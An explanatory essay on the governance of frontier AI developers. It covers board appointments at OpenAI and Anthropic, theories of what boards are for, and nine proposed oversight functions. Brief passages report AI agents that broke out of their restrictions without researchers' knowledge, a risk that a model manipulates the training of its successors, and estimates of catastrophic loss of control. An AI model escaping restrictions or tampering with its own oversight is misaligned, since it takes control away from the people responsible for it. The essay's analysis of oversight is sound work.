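# What the board of a frontier AI developer must do, and how outsiders can check that it does

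## What a frontier AI developer's board is and who appoints it

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. The highest authority inside a company is normally its board of directors, a small group of people who meet several times a year and can appoint or dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their technology could do great harm as well as great good. Both have taken the choice of most or all directors away from ordinary investors, so that the board can put the company's mission ahead of its profits when the two conflict. Outsiders can read many of the rules for these arrangements but cannot see most of what the directors do under them.

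### How a board works

Shareholders own a company and usually elect its directors, with one vote per share. The directors make the largest decisions, while the officers (the chief executive, the finance chief and other senior managers) run the business. An officer can also be a director, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is. An independent director has no job at the company and no other close tie to it. A full board cannot examine every subject in depth, so it assigns some to committees of a few directors. An audit committee reviews the accounts, and a nominating committee looks for new directors. AI developers have recently added safety committees.

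Anthropic argues in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its explanation of the company's design, that every key accountability mechanism in corporate law pushes directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests, and so is OpenAI's business. But PBC status does not change who elects the directors, and a director who angers the voters can still lose the seat.

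Most directors are also part-timers. Vas Narasimhan, who sits on Anthropic's board, runs the drug maker Novartis full-time. Nobody in that position can read all the test results for each new model. Staff run the tests, managers summarise the results, and the officers largely decide which summaries reach the board and how much meeting time they get. The board therefore relies mostly on managers for information about their own work. A director can ask for more, talk to staff or bring in outside experts, but first has to suspect that something is missing from the board papers.

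### OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit business in 2019. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, it has had two main legal bodies, each with its own board. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC builds and sells the models. According to OpenAI's announcement of the change, *Built to benefit everyone*, both share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

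Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, puts the Foundation's stake in the company at 26%, which would not normally be enough to choose a board alone. But the Foundation has special voting rights that no other shareholder has, and according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. Accounts differ on whether anyone else can remove a director. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, citing the Delaware attorney general's announcement, reports that the Foundation has the sole power both to appoint and to remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, an advocacy group's assessment of the deal, says that only the Foundation can appoint directors but that its right to remove them is not exclusive. If the second account is correct, other shareholders might be able to remove a director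 whom the Foundation wanted to keep, though the Foundation would still choose the successor. The Foundation itself has no shareholders, and its sitting directors choose new ones, as is usual in nonprofits.

OpenAI's page lists eight Foundation directors: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, retired general Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Three people have joined since. In July 2026, with a possible stock market listing ahead, OpenAI named two bank chiefs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to its boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September, Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI systems under human control, joined the Foundation's board. The Foundation therefore has eleven directors as of December 2026, unless someone has left without an announcement.

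The two boards have mostly the same members, and Transformer called them virtually identical at the time of the reorganisation. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano sits on that board and attends the company's as a non-voting observer. The other Foundation directors sit on both boards, so if they used the Foundation's right to replace the company's directors, they would be replacing themselves. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, worries about how a seat on the business side affects a nonprofit director's judgement: "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

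It therefore matters that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees safety and can halt the release of a model, is a committee of the Foundation's board, not the company's. Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it, and Christiano is a member. Neither has a vote on the company's board, though Christiano can follow its discussions as an observer.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent. Two special shares give their holders control over elections to its board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the 26 October prospectus for its initial public offering. One share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. It lets them elect and remove a majority of the board, which is four of the seven directors. The other belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Anthropic's seven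 co-founders. The founders' share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders in general, including the election of the other three directors. Each co-founder has one vote on how Founder LLC votes.

Ordinary shares carry the other 49.9% of the vote, and the founders own some of those shares. Each founder will keep about 1.6% of the total vote through personal holdings, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so the seven together control roughly 61% if they vote alike. Public investors, whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026, cannot outvote the founders on any matter put to shareholders as a whole.

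According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but they can elect directors who might or remove directors who will not. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. When the founders' special share is gone, the board divides into three groups with three-year terms, which makes it slow to replace.

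Much therefore depends on who the trustees are. The trust should have five trustees but has four: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs it and heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair; and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The fifth place has been vacant since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive. A trustee who may later want a job at the company is less detached than the word "disinterested" suggests, though Cuéllar's move does not prove that he was lenient with Anthropic as a trustee. Anthropic has stated that sitting trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". The prospectus puts AI safety first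 among the kinds of expertise the trustees should have, yet none of the four made a career in it. Mowshowitz's judgement that the trust looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety seems fair.

Anthropic discloses less about its board than a listed company would be expected to. When Narasimhan joined in April 2026, the company announced that directors appointed by the trust now formed a majority, which means at least four of the seven seats. The other six directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board; Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital; Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent; the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. R&D World's *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026) could trace only Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan to the trust, because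 Anthropic had not identified the fourth appointee. Liddell is the most likely, since the other three directors are two founders and a partner at an investor.

By November, the published lists of directors no longer included Kreps. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* profile of Narasimhan names the other six directors but not Kreps, as does the same outlet's table of insiders' shares. Neither explains the omission, which is weak evidence that he left. The trust's directors make up a majority of what the prospectus calls "the authorized members" of the board, meaning all seats, filled or vacant. If Kreps has left and his seat is empty, the trust's appointees are three of the six sitting directors and cannot outvote the others until the trustees fill the vacancy.

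Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. Narasimhan has relevant experience from years of taking medicines through regulators, and Liddell was finance chief at Microsoft and General Motors. Neither is an AI researcher, whereas Kolter and Christiano at OpenAI both are, so Anthropic's committee probably relies more on staff to interpret technical evidence. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq's rules normally keep company executives off that committee, but they exempt a "controlled company", in which a single holder chooses most of the directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but directors can have one. Financial Express lists 176,050 shares for Narasimhan, and a charitable fund that Hastings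 established has expressed interest in buying up to $300 million worth.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's listed parent company. Alphabet's directors are responsible for it, as well as for search and advertising. No separate body appoints any of them to oversee AI safety.

Mark Zuckerberg can decide who sits on Meta's board because he controls more than half of the voting power with less than 15% of the shares, as Weinberg reported for The Information. Elon Musk merged xAI with SpaceX, according to Arroyo (2026) in *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*, and SpaceX gave him shares with extra votes before its listing in June 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts that listing, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic's plan to spread it among seven people.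 Directors at Meta or SpaceX can object to what the chief executive does, but he can remove them. No single person has that much voting power at OpenAI or Anthropic, so their boards can at least formally refuse the chief executive.

### Power, information, use and effect

An organisation chart can show only that a board, trust or committee holds a power. That power protects people only if its holders have enough information to know when to use it, they do use it, and the company changes what it does as a result. Each of these steps can fail even when the earlier ones succeed.

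Anthropic's trustees can remove four directors, but there is little public information on whether they know enough to judge when they should. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a right to advance notice of certain key actions by the board, and Weinberg cites an unnamed source for the claim that trustees often attend board meetings. Both would give the trustees access to information that is probably useful, but they don't show what the trustees were told or what they asked.

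It is harder to judge whether a board uses its powers, because a power can go unused for good reasons. A safety committee that has never stopped a release may have had nothing to stop, may have got its way in private earlier, or may not have looked. If the committee does nothing, a release goes ahead when the committee only has the power to step in, but is held back when every release needs its approval. Published accounts of OpenAI disagree about the committee's role. Stokel-Walker writes that the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and that the SSC can step in. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says the committee makes the final decision.

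Using a power fully may still achieve little. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and four days later he was on his way back. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong that predates the prospectus, cites that episode as a warning against assuming that real power in an AI company matches power on paper. Effect is also the step that needs the most evidence, because showing it requires comparing what the officers did with what they would have done if the board had not intervened.

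Christiano had this problem in mind when he joined the Foundation's board. While working at OpenAI, he had helped develop a standard method of training language models from human feedback. He left in 2021 and later founded a research centre on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He wrote that the rest of the world should judge OpenAI and every other developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

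Part of Christiano's own statement would fail this demanding test. He adds that he is encouraged by how seriously the other members of the SSC, the board and the leadership take these issues. He is better placed to know than almost anyone, and he has a reputation to lose, but outsiders cannot check the claim. Kolter's work as chair is no easier for them to judge. That September, OpenAI was facing questions about AI agents that had broken out of their restrictions without its researchers' knowledge. Сизов reports that Kolter had not commented in public, and OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked for his view. The public record does not show whether the committee spent weeks on those incidents or hardly any time at all. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that such questions are so hard to settle because the law does not require the companies to publish very much.

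## Theories of what boards are for

Whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has done enough depends on what a board is supposed to do, so even a full record of the committee's meetings wouldn't settle the question. Company law in most countries gives the board authority over a company's affairs and lets the directors decide how to use it. Researchers in economics, management and sociology have proposed fuller answers, mostly with listed companies and charities in mind. They disagree about how far managers deserve trust, and so about whether directors should spend their time checking managers or helping them.

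### Control, service and strategy

*Boards of Directors and Corporate Financial Performance* (Zahra and Pearce, 1989) reviews the research on whether boards affect companies' financial results and sorts directors' work into three roles. In the control role, directors choose the chief executive, monitor how that person and the company perform, and find a replacement if necessary. In the service role, they advise managers, make useful contacts and lend the company their reputation. In the strategy role, they help set the company's mission and direction.

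In Zahra and Pearce's model, a board's attributes (its composition, members' characteristics, structure and way of working) influence how well it performs these roles, which in turn influences the company's results. Outsiders can count the independent directors in an annual report more easily than they can observe how a board performs its roles. Hendry and Kiel (2004), in *The Role of the Board in Firm Strategy*, complain that researchers have used such attributes as stand-ins for the strategy role instead of measuring it directly.

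Measures of board structure, such as the number of independent directors, have not explained much about company performance. *The roles played by boards of directors* (Squires and Elnahla, 2020) cites a 1998 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, that found no support for a link between board structure and performance. *Can Directors Impact Performance?* (Nicholson and Kiel, 2007) similarly concludes from the wider literature that, after some 15 years of growing interest, researchers had failed to identify a clear link between boards and results. Boards may matter less than people think, but it seems at least as likely that the number of independent directors is a poor guide to what those directors do.

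The control role is supported mainly by agency theory, which economists developed to explain what happens when one person (the principal) hires another (the agent) to make decisions. In a company, shareholders are the principals and managers are their agents. Agency theorists assume that managers will sometimes put their own interests first, for example by expanding the company because the head of a larger company earns more. Squires and Elnahla trace the standard account to Jensen and Meckling, two economists who in 1976 divided the cost of this problem into three parts: the owners' spending on monitoring managers, the managers' effort on reports and other assurances, and the remaining loss from decisions that still go against the owners. More monitoring can reduce the remaining loss but never removes it, and past some point extra monitoring costs more than it saves.

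The best way to control managers also depends on what the principal can measure. Owners who want profit can tie managers' pay to profit. If the desired result is hard to define or measure, the principal may do better to watch what the managers do. Public missions are usually hard to measure. For example, there is no unit of benefit to humanity on which to base a chief executive's pay. The directors of an organisation with such a mission therefore have to rely more on observing conduct, which takes more time and information than reading the accounts.

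### Whether strategy is a separate role

Most writers accept that directors have some responsibility for strategy, but they disagree about what directors do to meet it and whether this work should have its own category. In *Boards of Directors*, Johnson, Ellstrand and Daily (1996) reviewed the research that followed Zahra and Pearce under the headings of control, service and resource dependence. They had no heading for strategy. Squires and Elnahla use only control and service, and put strategy under service. In their scheme, a director who questions a plan to enter a new market is performing a service by helping managers think.

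Hendry and Kiel treat strategy as a way of controlling managers. They distinguish strategic control, in which directors attend to managers' plans and conduct, from financial control, in which directors set targets and judge the results. The balance between the two depends on how powerful the board is, how uncertain the company's environment is, and how much more the managers know than the directors. Zahra and Pearce had already argued that agency theory implies a large role for the board in strategy, though they admitted there was "little documentation" for the claim.

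Whether directors are providing a service or exercising control depends on who makes the final decision. When they doubt a merger, they are only giving advice if the chief executive is free to ignore them, but they are exercising control if they withhold the money until the terms change. Directors also make some decisions themselves, such as selling the company, listing its shares or rewriting its mission, and these don't fit well into either category. They do fit a definition that Hendry and Kiel take from Judge and Zeithaml, "making nonroutine, organization-wide resource allocation decisions" that affect long-term performance.

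Decisions of that size are a good reason to keep strategy separate. A board can check expenses and test results carefully and still approve an expansion that makes every later check harder. Strategy also leaves different evidence from advice, since a merger vote normally produces a resolution and a set of papers, while advice given by telephone may leave no record.

### Six roles and their theories

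Hung (1998), in *A typology of the theories of the roles of governing boards*, expanded the list from three roles to six and matched each with a theory. One is control, again matched with agency theory. The others are the linking, coordinating, strategic, support and maintenance roles.

Linking comes from resource dependence theory. Every organisation needs things it cannot produce for itself, such as money, permits and information, and well-connected directors help secure them. *Understanding the governance of non-profit organizations* (Cornforth, 2001) gives the example of British voluntary groups that depend on local government for part of their support and give the local authority seats on their boards. However, a director who joined through a funder or supplier may be less inclined to challenge the organisation's dealings with it.

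Hung pairs the coordinating role with stakeholder theory. Its supporters hold that an organisation has responsibilities to employees, customers, neighbours and others as well as to its owners. On this view, the board settles conflicts among these groups, and the obvious way to ensure that it does is to give them seats. When Cornforth wrote, state-funded schools in Britain had to include parents, teachers and people from the local education authority on their governing bodies. Giving such groups seats on company boards was far more controversial.

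The strategic role rests on stewardship theory, which makes the opposite assumption about managers to agency theory. Stewardship theorists think that managers want to do a good job, partly for the satisfaction of difficult work and the respect of their colleagues. If so, directors waste their time policing managers and should help them make better decisions. The company should then choose directors for their expertise, and executives on the board are an advantage because they know the business.

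Support is an odd item on the list, since no company would put it in a charter. It comes from managerial hegemony theory, according to which managers run the company and the board approves what they have already decided. Hendry and Kiel collect five explanations for how managers get into this position:

- Scattered shareholders are too weak to oppose them.
- Managers know far more about the business than outside directors.
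- A profitable company can pay for its plans from its own earnings and need not persuade investors.
- Managers often choose the directors.
- Executives who sit on the board depend on the chief executive for pay and promotion.

Critics reply that directors can still dismiss the chief executive, and that large investors have become strong enough to resist managers. The power of dismissal does limit the chief executive, but less so if directors hear about the company mainly from the chief executive.

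Hung's list mixes duties with an account of how boards fail, and the theories behind it contradict each other, so it is not a job description. In *Theorizing about board governance of nonprofit organizations*, Hough, McGregor-Lowndes and Ryan (2005) point out that evidence against agency theory is normally evidence for stewardship theory. They doubt that anyone will find a single theory for all boards, or even for all nonprofit boards, and think small theories that fit particular situations are more useful. Hung was more hopeful and called for a new theory of what boards do.

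### The institutional role and decoupling

The maintenance role comes from institutional theory, a branch of sociology. Institutional theorists argue that organisations survive partly by looking the way society expects. People expect a hospital to have a surgery department and a large company to have a personnel department, and an organisation without the expected parts seems improper. In the maintenance role, the board keeps the organisation in line with these expectations and helps it appear legitimate to outsiders.

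This extends the three roles because control, service and strategy all concern how well a company is run, usually for its owners. A charity has no owners in that sense. Cornforth asks whether the principal would be the founders, the funders, the members or the people the charity helps. English trust law, which shapes many British charities, avoids the question by binding the trustees to a purpose. They must make sure that the staff carry out the founders' wishes as recorded in the trust deed, and they may not profit from the trust.

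In *Understanding the Behavior of Nonprofit Boards of Directors* (2003), Judith Miller-Millesen combined institutional theory, agency theory and resource dependence theory to explain why nonprofit boards behave so differently from one another. Her framework links a board's behaviour to the organisation's environment and to features of the board itself. A board under pressure from funders and regulators to look well run may focus on meeting their expectations, regardless of what its managers are doing.

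The board's wider task, which can be called its institutional role, is to keep the organisation to its stated purpose and to answer for it to society. Two American sociologists explained how an organisation can meet everyone's expectations of form while neglecting its purpose, so the institutional role includes more than Hung's maintenance role.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organisation's formal structure, meaning its offices, policies and procedures, from its daily work. They argued that many organisations adopt formal structures because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as a mark of a responsible organisation. Earlier theorists had mostly assumed that organisations adopt them to coordinate work efficiently. Meyer and Rowan called the beliefs behind such structures myths because people assume the benefits without checking.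 In one of their examples, organisations added safety programmes as safety became a public issue with its own laws and specialists.

An organisation gains legitimacy from such a programme whether or not the programme works, but acting on it can be expensive. A factory's safety office, for example, may have the power to stop production. Each stoppage costs money on top of the office's salaries. The managers would lose the confidence of regulators and customers if they closed the office, but they would lose output if they followed all its advice. The easy course is to keep the office and let production go on much as before.

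This is called decoupling, which means adopting a structure or policy for legitimacy without acting on it. Organisations of this kind tend to avoid close inspection because it would expose the gap. Meyer and Rowan found that they rely instead on a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which people assume that everyone else is doing the job their title describes. Decoupling doesn't require anyone to lie. The safety officers in the factory may be sincere and hard-working even though no production manager reads their reports.

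DiMaggio and Powell (1983) explained why so many organisations have the same structures. Governments and funders demand them, professionals carry them from one employer to the next, and managers who do not know what works copy organisations they respect. Organisations can end up alike even when each choice is reasonable on its own. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, notes that many later researchers reversed the argument. They treated similarity as the reason practices spread, when the original claim was that the spread of practices can produce similarity. The fact that several companies have the same kind of committee is therefore weak evidence about whether it works, although they may have copied it because it did.

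Managerial hegemony theory also predicts boards that are mostly for show, but the cause and the remedy are different. If managers have captured the board, it may help to have someone else choose the directors and supply their information. That will help less if the board is ceremonial because investors, regulators and journalists are satisfied once they see that it exists. In that case, they would have to start asking what the board does.

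Institutional theory gives a reason to suspect decoupling but cannot establish it in a particular company. Its most useful prediction for an outsider is that if a structure is mainly for show, few people will test whether it works, and those who do will have vague criteria. A company that lets a capable outsider examine its safety committee gives up some of the protection from scrutiny that decoupling needs.

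### Tracing a failure to its cause

After corporate scandals, reformers tend to prescribe more independent directors. *A Framework for Diagnosing Board Effectiveness* (Nicholson and Kiel, 2004) objects that independence is only one of the things a board needs, and offers a model for finding which are missing. Their companion article, *Breakthrough board performance* (2004), warns boards against acting on the recommendations of any single theory.

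Nicholson and Kiel's diagnostic framework starts with inputs, such as the company's history, its constitution and the laws it operates under. A right to dismiss the chief executive is one of these inputs. The inputs lead to a particular mix of "board intellectual capital", the resources that directors can draw on when they work together. It has four components. Human capital is the directors' knowledge and skill, and social capital is their relationships with each other, with managers and with people outside the company. Structural capital consists of procedures, committees and routines for getting information. Cultural capital is the board's shared values and norms, including whether directors feel able to disagree.

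The board uses this capital to carry out its roles, which *Boards of Directors* (Asahak, Albrecht and colleagues, 2018) summarises as controlling, monitoring, advising and providing resources. The outcomes are the company's performance and the effectiveness of the board as a group and of each director. Nicholson and Kiel think that boards need different strengths, because a board's capital should match the roles that its company requires of it. A young company that is short of money may need directors who know investors, while a large bank may need directors who can analyse a balance sheet in detail.

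An investigator uses the framework by working backwards from a failure. Suppose a drug company's board approves a medicine whose trial data showed clear signs of danger. The directors may have lacked the legal right to delay it, which is a fault in the inputs. They may have had that right but had no one who could interpret the data, or their expert may have received the papers the night before the meeting. Perhaps the expert read them in time but kept quiet because directors at that company did not contradict the head of research. Or the board may have thought its job was to help sell the medicine and never considered that it should also check it.

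Each explanation implies a different remedy. Adding a statistician to the board would supply missing expertise but wouldn't fix board papers that arrive late. An independent director with no scientific training might solve none of these problems, which is why Nicholson and Kiel distrust reforms that only make boards more independent.

The framework is of limited use for proving things. It yields no score, and after a failure an investigator can usually find something wrong with every part of a board. It also depends on facts about papers, friendships and habits that outsiders rarely get. Small studies have tested some of the links. *Who do you know, or what do you know?*, a study of 16 South African nonprofits, found structural capital sufficient for monitoring and social capital sufficient for advice. The sample is too small to settle much, but the result fits the idea that a board can be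 well equipped for one role and not for another.

### When one role gets in the way of another

A board with the right people and procedures might still be unable to perform all its roles well at once. Cornforth argues that the theories conflict because the work itself does. In his view, writers should stop looking for the one correct theory and treat the contradictions as tensions that boards have to manage. He calls these paradoxes and describes four:

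- Directors may sit on the board as experts or as representatives of a group, and the best representative may know little about the business.
- The board has to ensure conformance, which means examining the past and avoiding risk, and also performance, which means looking ahead and sometimes accepting risk.
- Directors have to control managers and also be their partners.
- Directors may feel accountable to several groups, or be unsure to whom they are accountable, while the law requires them to act in the interests of the organisation.

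Cornforth uses Scottish school boards to illustrate the pull towards partnership. Parents sat on these boards to speak for other parents, but in 1995 the convenor of the Scottish Parent Teacher Council complained that some of them had come to identify with management and united to defend the head teacher. Even without bribes or threats, working closely with someone makes it harder to oppose that person. But a director who stays distant enough to oppose the chief executive may not understand the business well enough to help.

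The complaint is an anecdote, and Cornforth's argument is mainly conceptual. The economists Adams and Ferreira (2005) modelled the tension between control and partnership more exactly in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, a working paper published as a journal article in 2007. In their model, the board both advises and monitors the chief executive, who likes advice because it makes projects more successful but dislikes losing control over which project the company chooses. Information from the chief executive improves the board's advice, but it also shows the directors the company's other options, which makes them more likely to step in.

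The model has four stages. Shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The chief executive then learns something about the company's prospects and decides whether to tell the directors. The directors gather their own information and choose how closely to monitor. Finally, either the board takes over the decision or the chief executive keeps it and receives the board's advice.

A simplified version needs only a few symbols. Let *B* be what the chief executive gains from keeping control, *A* the value of advice from an informed board, and *a* the smaller value of advice from an uninformed one. Let *q* be the probability that an informed board takes over the decision, and *p* the lower probability that an uninformed board does. If the chief executive gets nothing when the board takes over, it pays to share information only when

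(1 − *q*)(*B* + *A*) > (1 − *p*)(*B* + *a*).

In an example with invented numbers, *B* = 10, *A* = 5 and *a* = 2. A friendly board takes over 10% of the time when uninformed and 20% when informed. The chief executive expects 0.8 × (10 + 5) = 12 from sharing information and 0.9 × (10 + 2) = 10.8 from staying silent, and so shares it. A strict board takes over 30% of the time when uninformed and 60% when informed. The chief executive then expects 0.4 × 15 = 6 from sharing and 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 from staying silent, and so says nothing. The strict board still takes over more often than the friendly one (30% against 20%), but with less knowledge, and its advice is worse the rest of the time.

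The outcome also depends on how much the chief executive cares about control. If *B* rises to 100, the chief executive withholds information even from the friendly board, because sharing it is worth 84 and staying silent is worth 91.8. A board would therefore have the most trouble getting information from a chief executive who cares a lot about control, which is the kind it most needs to watch.

Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders are sometimes better off with a board that is less independent of management. Rules that require more independent directors may therefore hurt the shareholders they are meant to protect. The conclusion does not apply in the same way to countries such as Germany, where one board manages the company and another supervises it, because chief executives can speak openly to advisers who do not also monitor them. Adams and Ferreira suggest that committees can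 achieve some of this separation within a single board, with the audit committee doing part of a supervisory board's work.

One of the argument's two main assumptions is that directors cannot simply punish a chief executive for withholding information. Adams and Ferreira defend it by arguing that part-time directors may not know what information they need. The assumption is reasonable for an unusual business decision. It is less convincing for a test result that the company must report to the board under a fixed rule, since the directors would notice if the report did not arrive.

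The other assumption is that the board depends heavily on the chief executive for its facts. The model includes a probability, *c*, that only the chief executive learns the important information; otherwise the board learns it too. As *c* falls, the chief executive can protect himself or herself by staying silent less often. Internal auditors who report straight to the board, or outside experts hired by the directors, would lower *c*. A strict board with such sources would need less goodwill from management. Adams (2009) later used a large survey of directors to examine whether the advisory role encourages chief executives to share information.

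The model also measures success by shareholder value. Directors whose main task is to prevent a rare disaster, such as those on an AI developer's safety committee, might accept worse business advice in return for stricter checks. They would still face the trade-off, because a wary chief executive may withhold the facts they need for those checks.

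## The functions a frontier AI developer's board must perform

The control, strategy, service and institutional roles are too broad to check. Almost any chair would say the board performs the control role. A specific task, such as approving each change to the company's safety rules, is easier to check because the directors either did it or didn't. The nine functions below are newly derived from the four roles, not taken from a law, a standard or an earlier study, and someone else could reasonably divide the work differently.

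1. Set the limit of acceptable risk, and approve the safety framework and its changes.
2. Review or decide training, internal use and release of models above a set level of danger.
3. Appoint, assess, pay and, if necessary, remove the chief executive.
4. Secure information that management does not filter.
5. Approve the company's direction and large compute commitments, with conditions for slowing or stopping.
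6. Supply expertise and frank advice.
7. Maintain links with regulators, scientists and other outside bodies.
8. Hold the company to its mission against investors, founders and staff.
9. Account truthfully to outsiders.

The first four functions belong to the control role, the fifth to strategy, the next two to service and the last two to the institutional role. Directors of a bank or a drug company would recognise most of them, but the work is different at a frontier AI developer.

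When an ordinary board does badly, shareholders usually lose the most. A frontier developer's worst mistakes would mainly harm people who are neither its shareholders nor its customers. Economists call such harms externalities, and Anthropic compares them to factory pollution and the risks that banks create for the financial system. Companies do sometimes pay for the harm eventually. According to The Straits Times, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise such issues. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so fear of having to pay will not make directors careful enough.

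An AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company, because staff use new models on the company's own systems and thieves may copy them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes one such danger that Anthropic added to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026: a model with access to sensitive systems might manipulate the training of its successors. The RSP is Anthropic's safety framework, the published policy in which a developer explains which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each level of capability requires.

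Decisions also come in quick succession. Anthropic lists four versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026, and version 3.4 (2026) followed on 8 July. Several of the changes were minor, but a board that meets once a quarter would still have to approve some of them between meetings or leave them to a committee or an officer.

### Control

Any company that trains a very powerful model imposes some risk on the public. The board has to decide how much risk is acceptable and define that limit precisely enough that a test result can show whether it has been exceeded. Directors depend on staff to design the tests and estimate how often a safeguard will fail, because they cannot do this themselves. But if the officers also choose the limit, they are setting the standard for their own work. Boards probably fail at this function most often when they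 approve a revised text as routine and do not notice that it changes the limit.

Anthropic's February revision, version 3.0, dropped a commitment in earlier versions to pause development and deployment if the company could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, less responsible developers would take the lead. Williams and Freund largely agree, and they prefer an honest statement of the company's constraints to a promise it would not keep. They add that the old commitment already had an exception for cases where competitors did not take similar precautions.

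In April, Anthropic made clear that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Every company has that freedom. It doesn't limit the company as a rule would, because it leaves the decision to whoever is in charge at the time instead of settling in advance when the company must stop. If the directors still approve the policy, as they did in 2025, they accepted this freedom in place of a rule, and it would be useful to know which alternatives they considered.

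A strict limit also gives a company a reason to conclude that its model is below the limit. Anthropic used this as an argument for rewriting its policy, since crossing a threshold under the old version could have meant very expensive safeguards or a pause. That same February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and needed more subjective judgement than it would like. The board should at least know who made such findings and whether the same person was responsible for releasing the model on time.

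The board's job is to set a level of danger above which it must review a model. Its review should cover continued training and internal use as well as release. Management runs the tests, operates the safeguards and decides everything below that level. Directors cannot approve every model, and if they tried they would be doing management's job. The board has failed in this function if it first reviews a dangerous model at release, when staff have already been using it for months.

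*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve companies' policies and found board-level oversight of risk at only three. It concluded that chief executives mostly kept wide discretion over whether to go ahead. OpenAI's policy allowed the board to reverse management's decisions, while Naver, a South Korean internet company, gave the final decision to the board or its risk committee. A power to reverse decisions works well for a product that the company can recall, but less well for an AI model, because people who have learned something dangerous from the model will still know it after the company switches the model off.

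Anthropic's board approved changes to the policy and received reports on models' capabilities and safeguards. Since version 3.0, the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a risk report if the decision to proceed rests partly on "marginal risk", the danger that Anthropic's model adds to what competitors' models already create. Williams and Freund suggest also requiring the board to approve every deployment of a model above a certain level of capability. They think this would be a relatively small burden, which seems right if the level is high enough that few models reach it.

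The board assesses the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. A bonus that depends on revenue and launch dates rewards speed. The chief executive has to choose and run the management team, because directors who interfere with that can no longer hold one person responsible for the results. Most companies' boards remove a chief executive for bad results, but an AI developer's board might have to remove one whose commercial results are excellent, against the wishes of investors and staff.

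OpenAI's directors tried to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 and failed. A scholar quoted by Fortune (2026) argues that the attempt left safety worse off, because Altman is still there and the directors and leading researchers who cared about safety have gone. That may be slightly too strong, since Adam D'Angelo, who voted for the dismissal, is still on the board. The episode suggests that directors must prepare for a dismissal long before they want one. They need a successor, reasons they can give in public, and some idea of what employees and investors will do. The same scholar doubts that OpenAI's present directors are any more constrained than those of 2023. If the scholar is right, the company still depends heavily on their judgement.

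Staff produce nearly all the evidence about a model, but a board does not have to rely on managers' summaries of it. The board can specify which results it must receive, meet the head of testing without the chief executive, and pay for outside tests. In many industries, boards also rely on internal audit, a unit independent of management that tests the company's controls.

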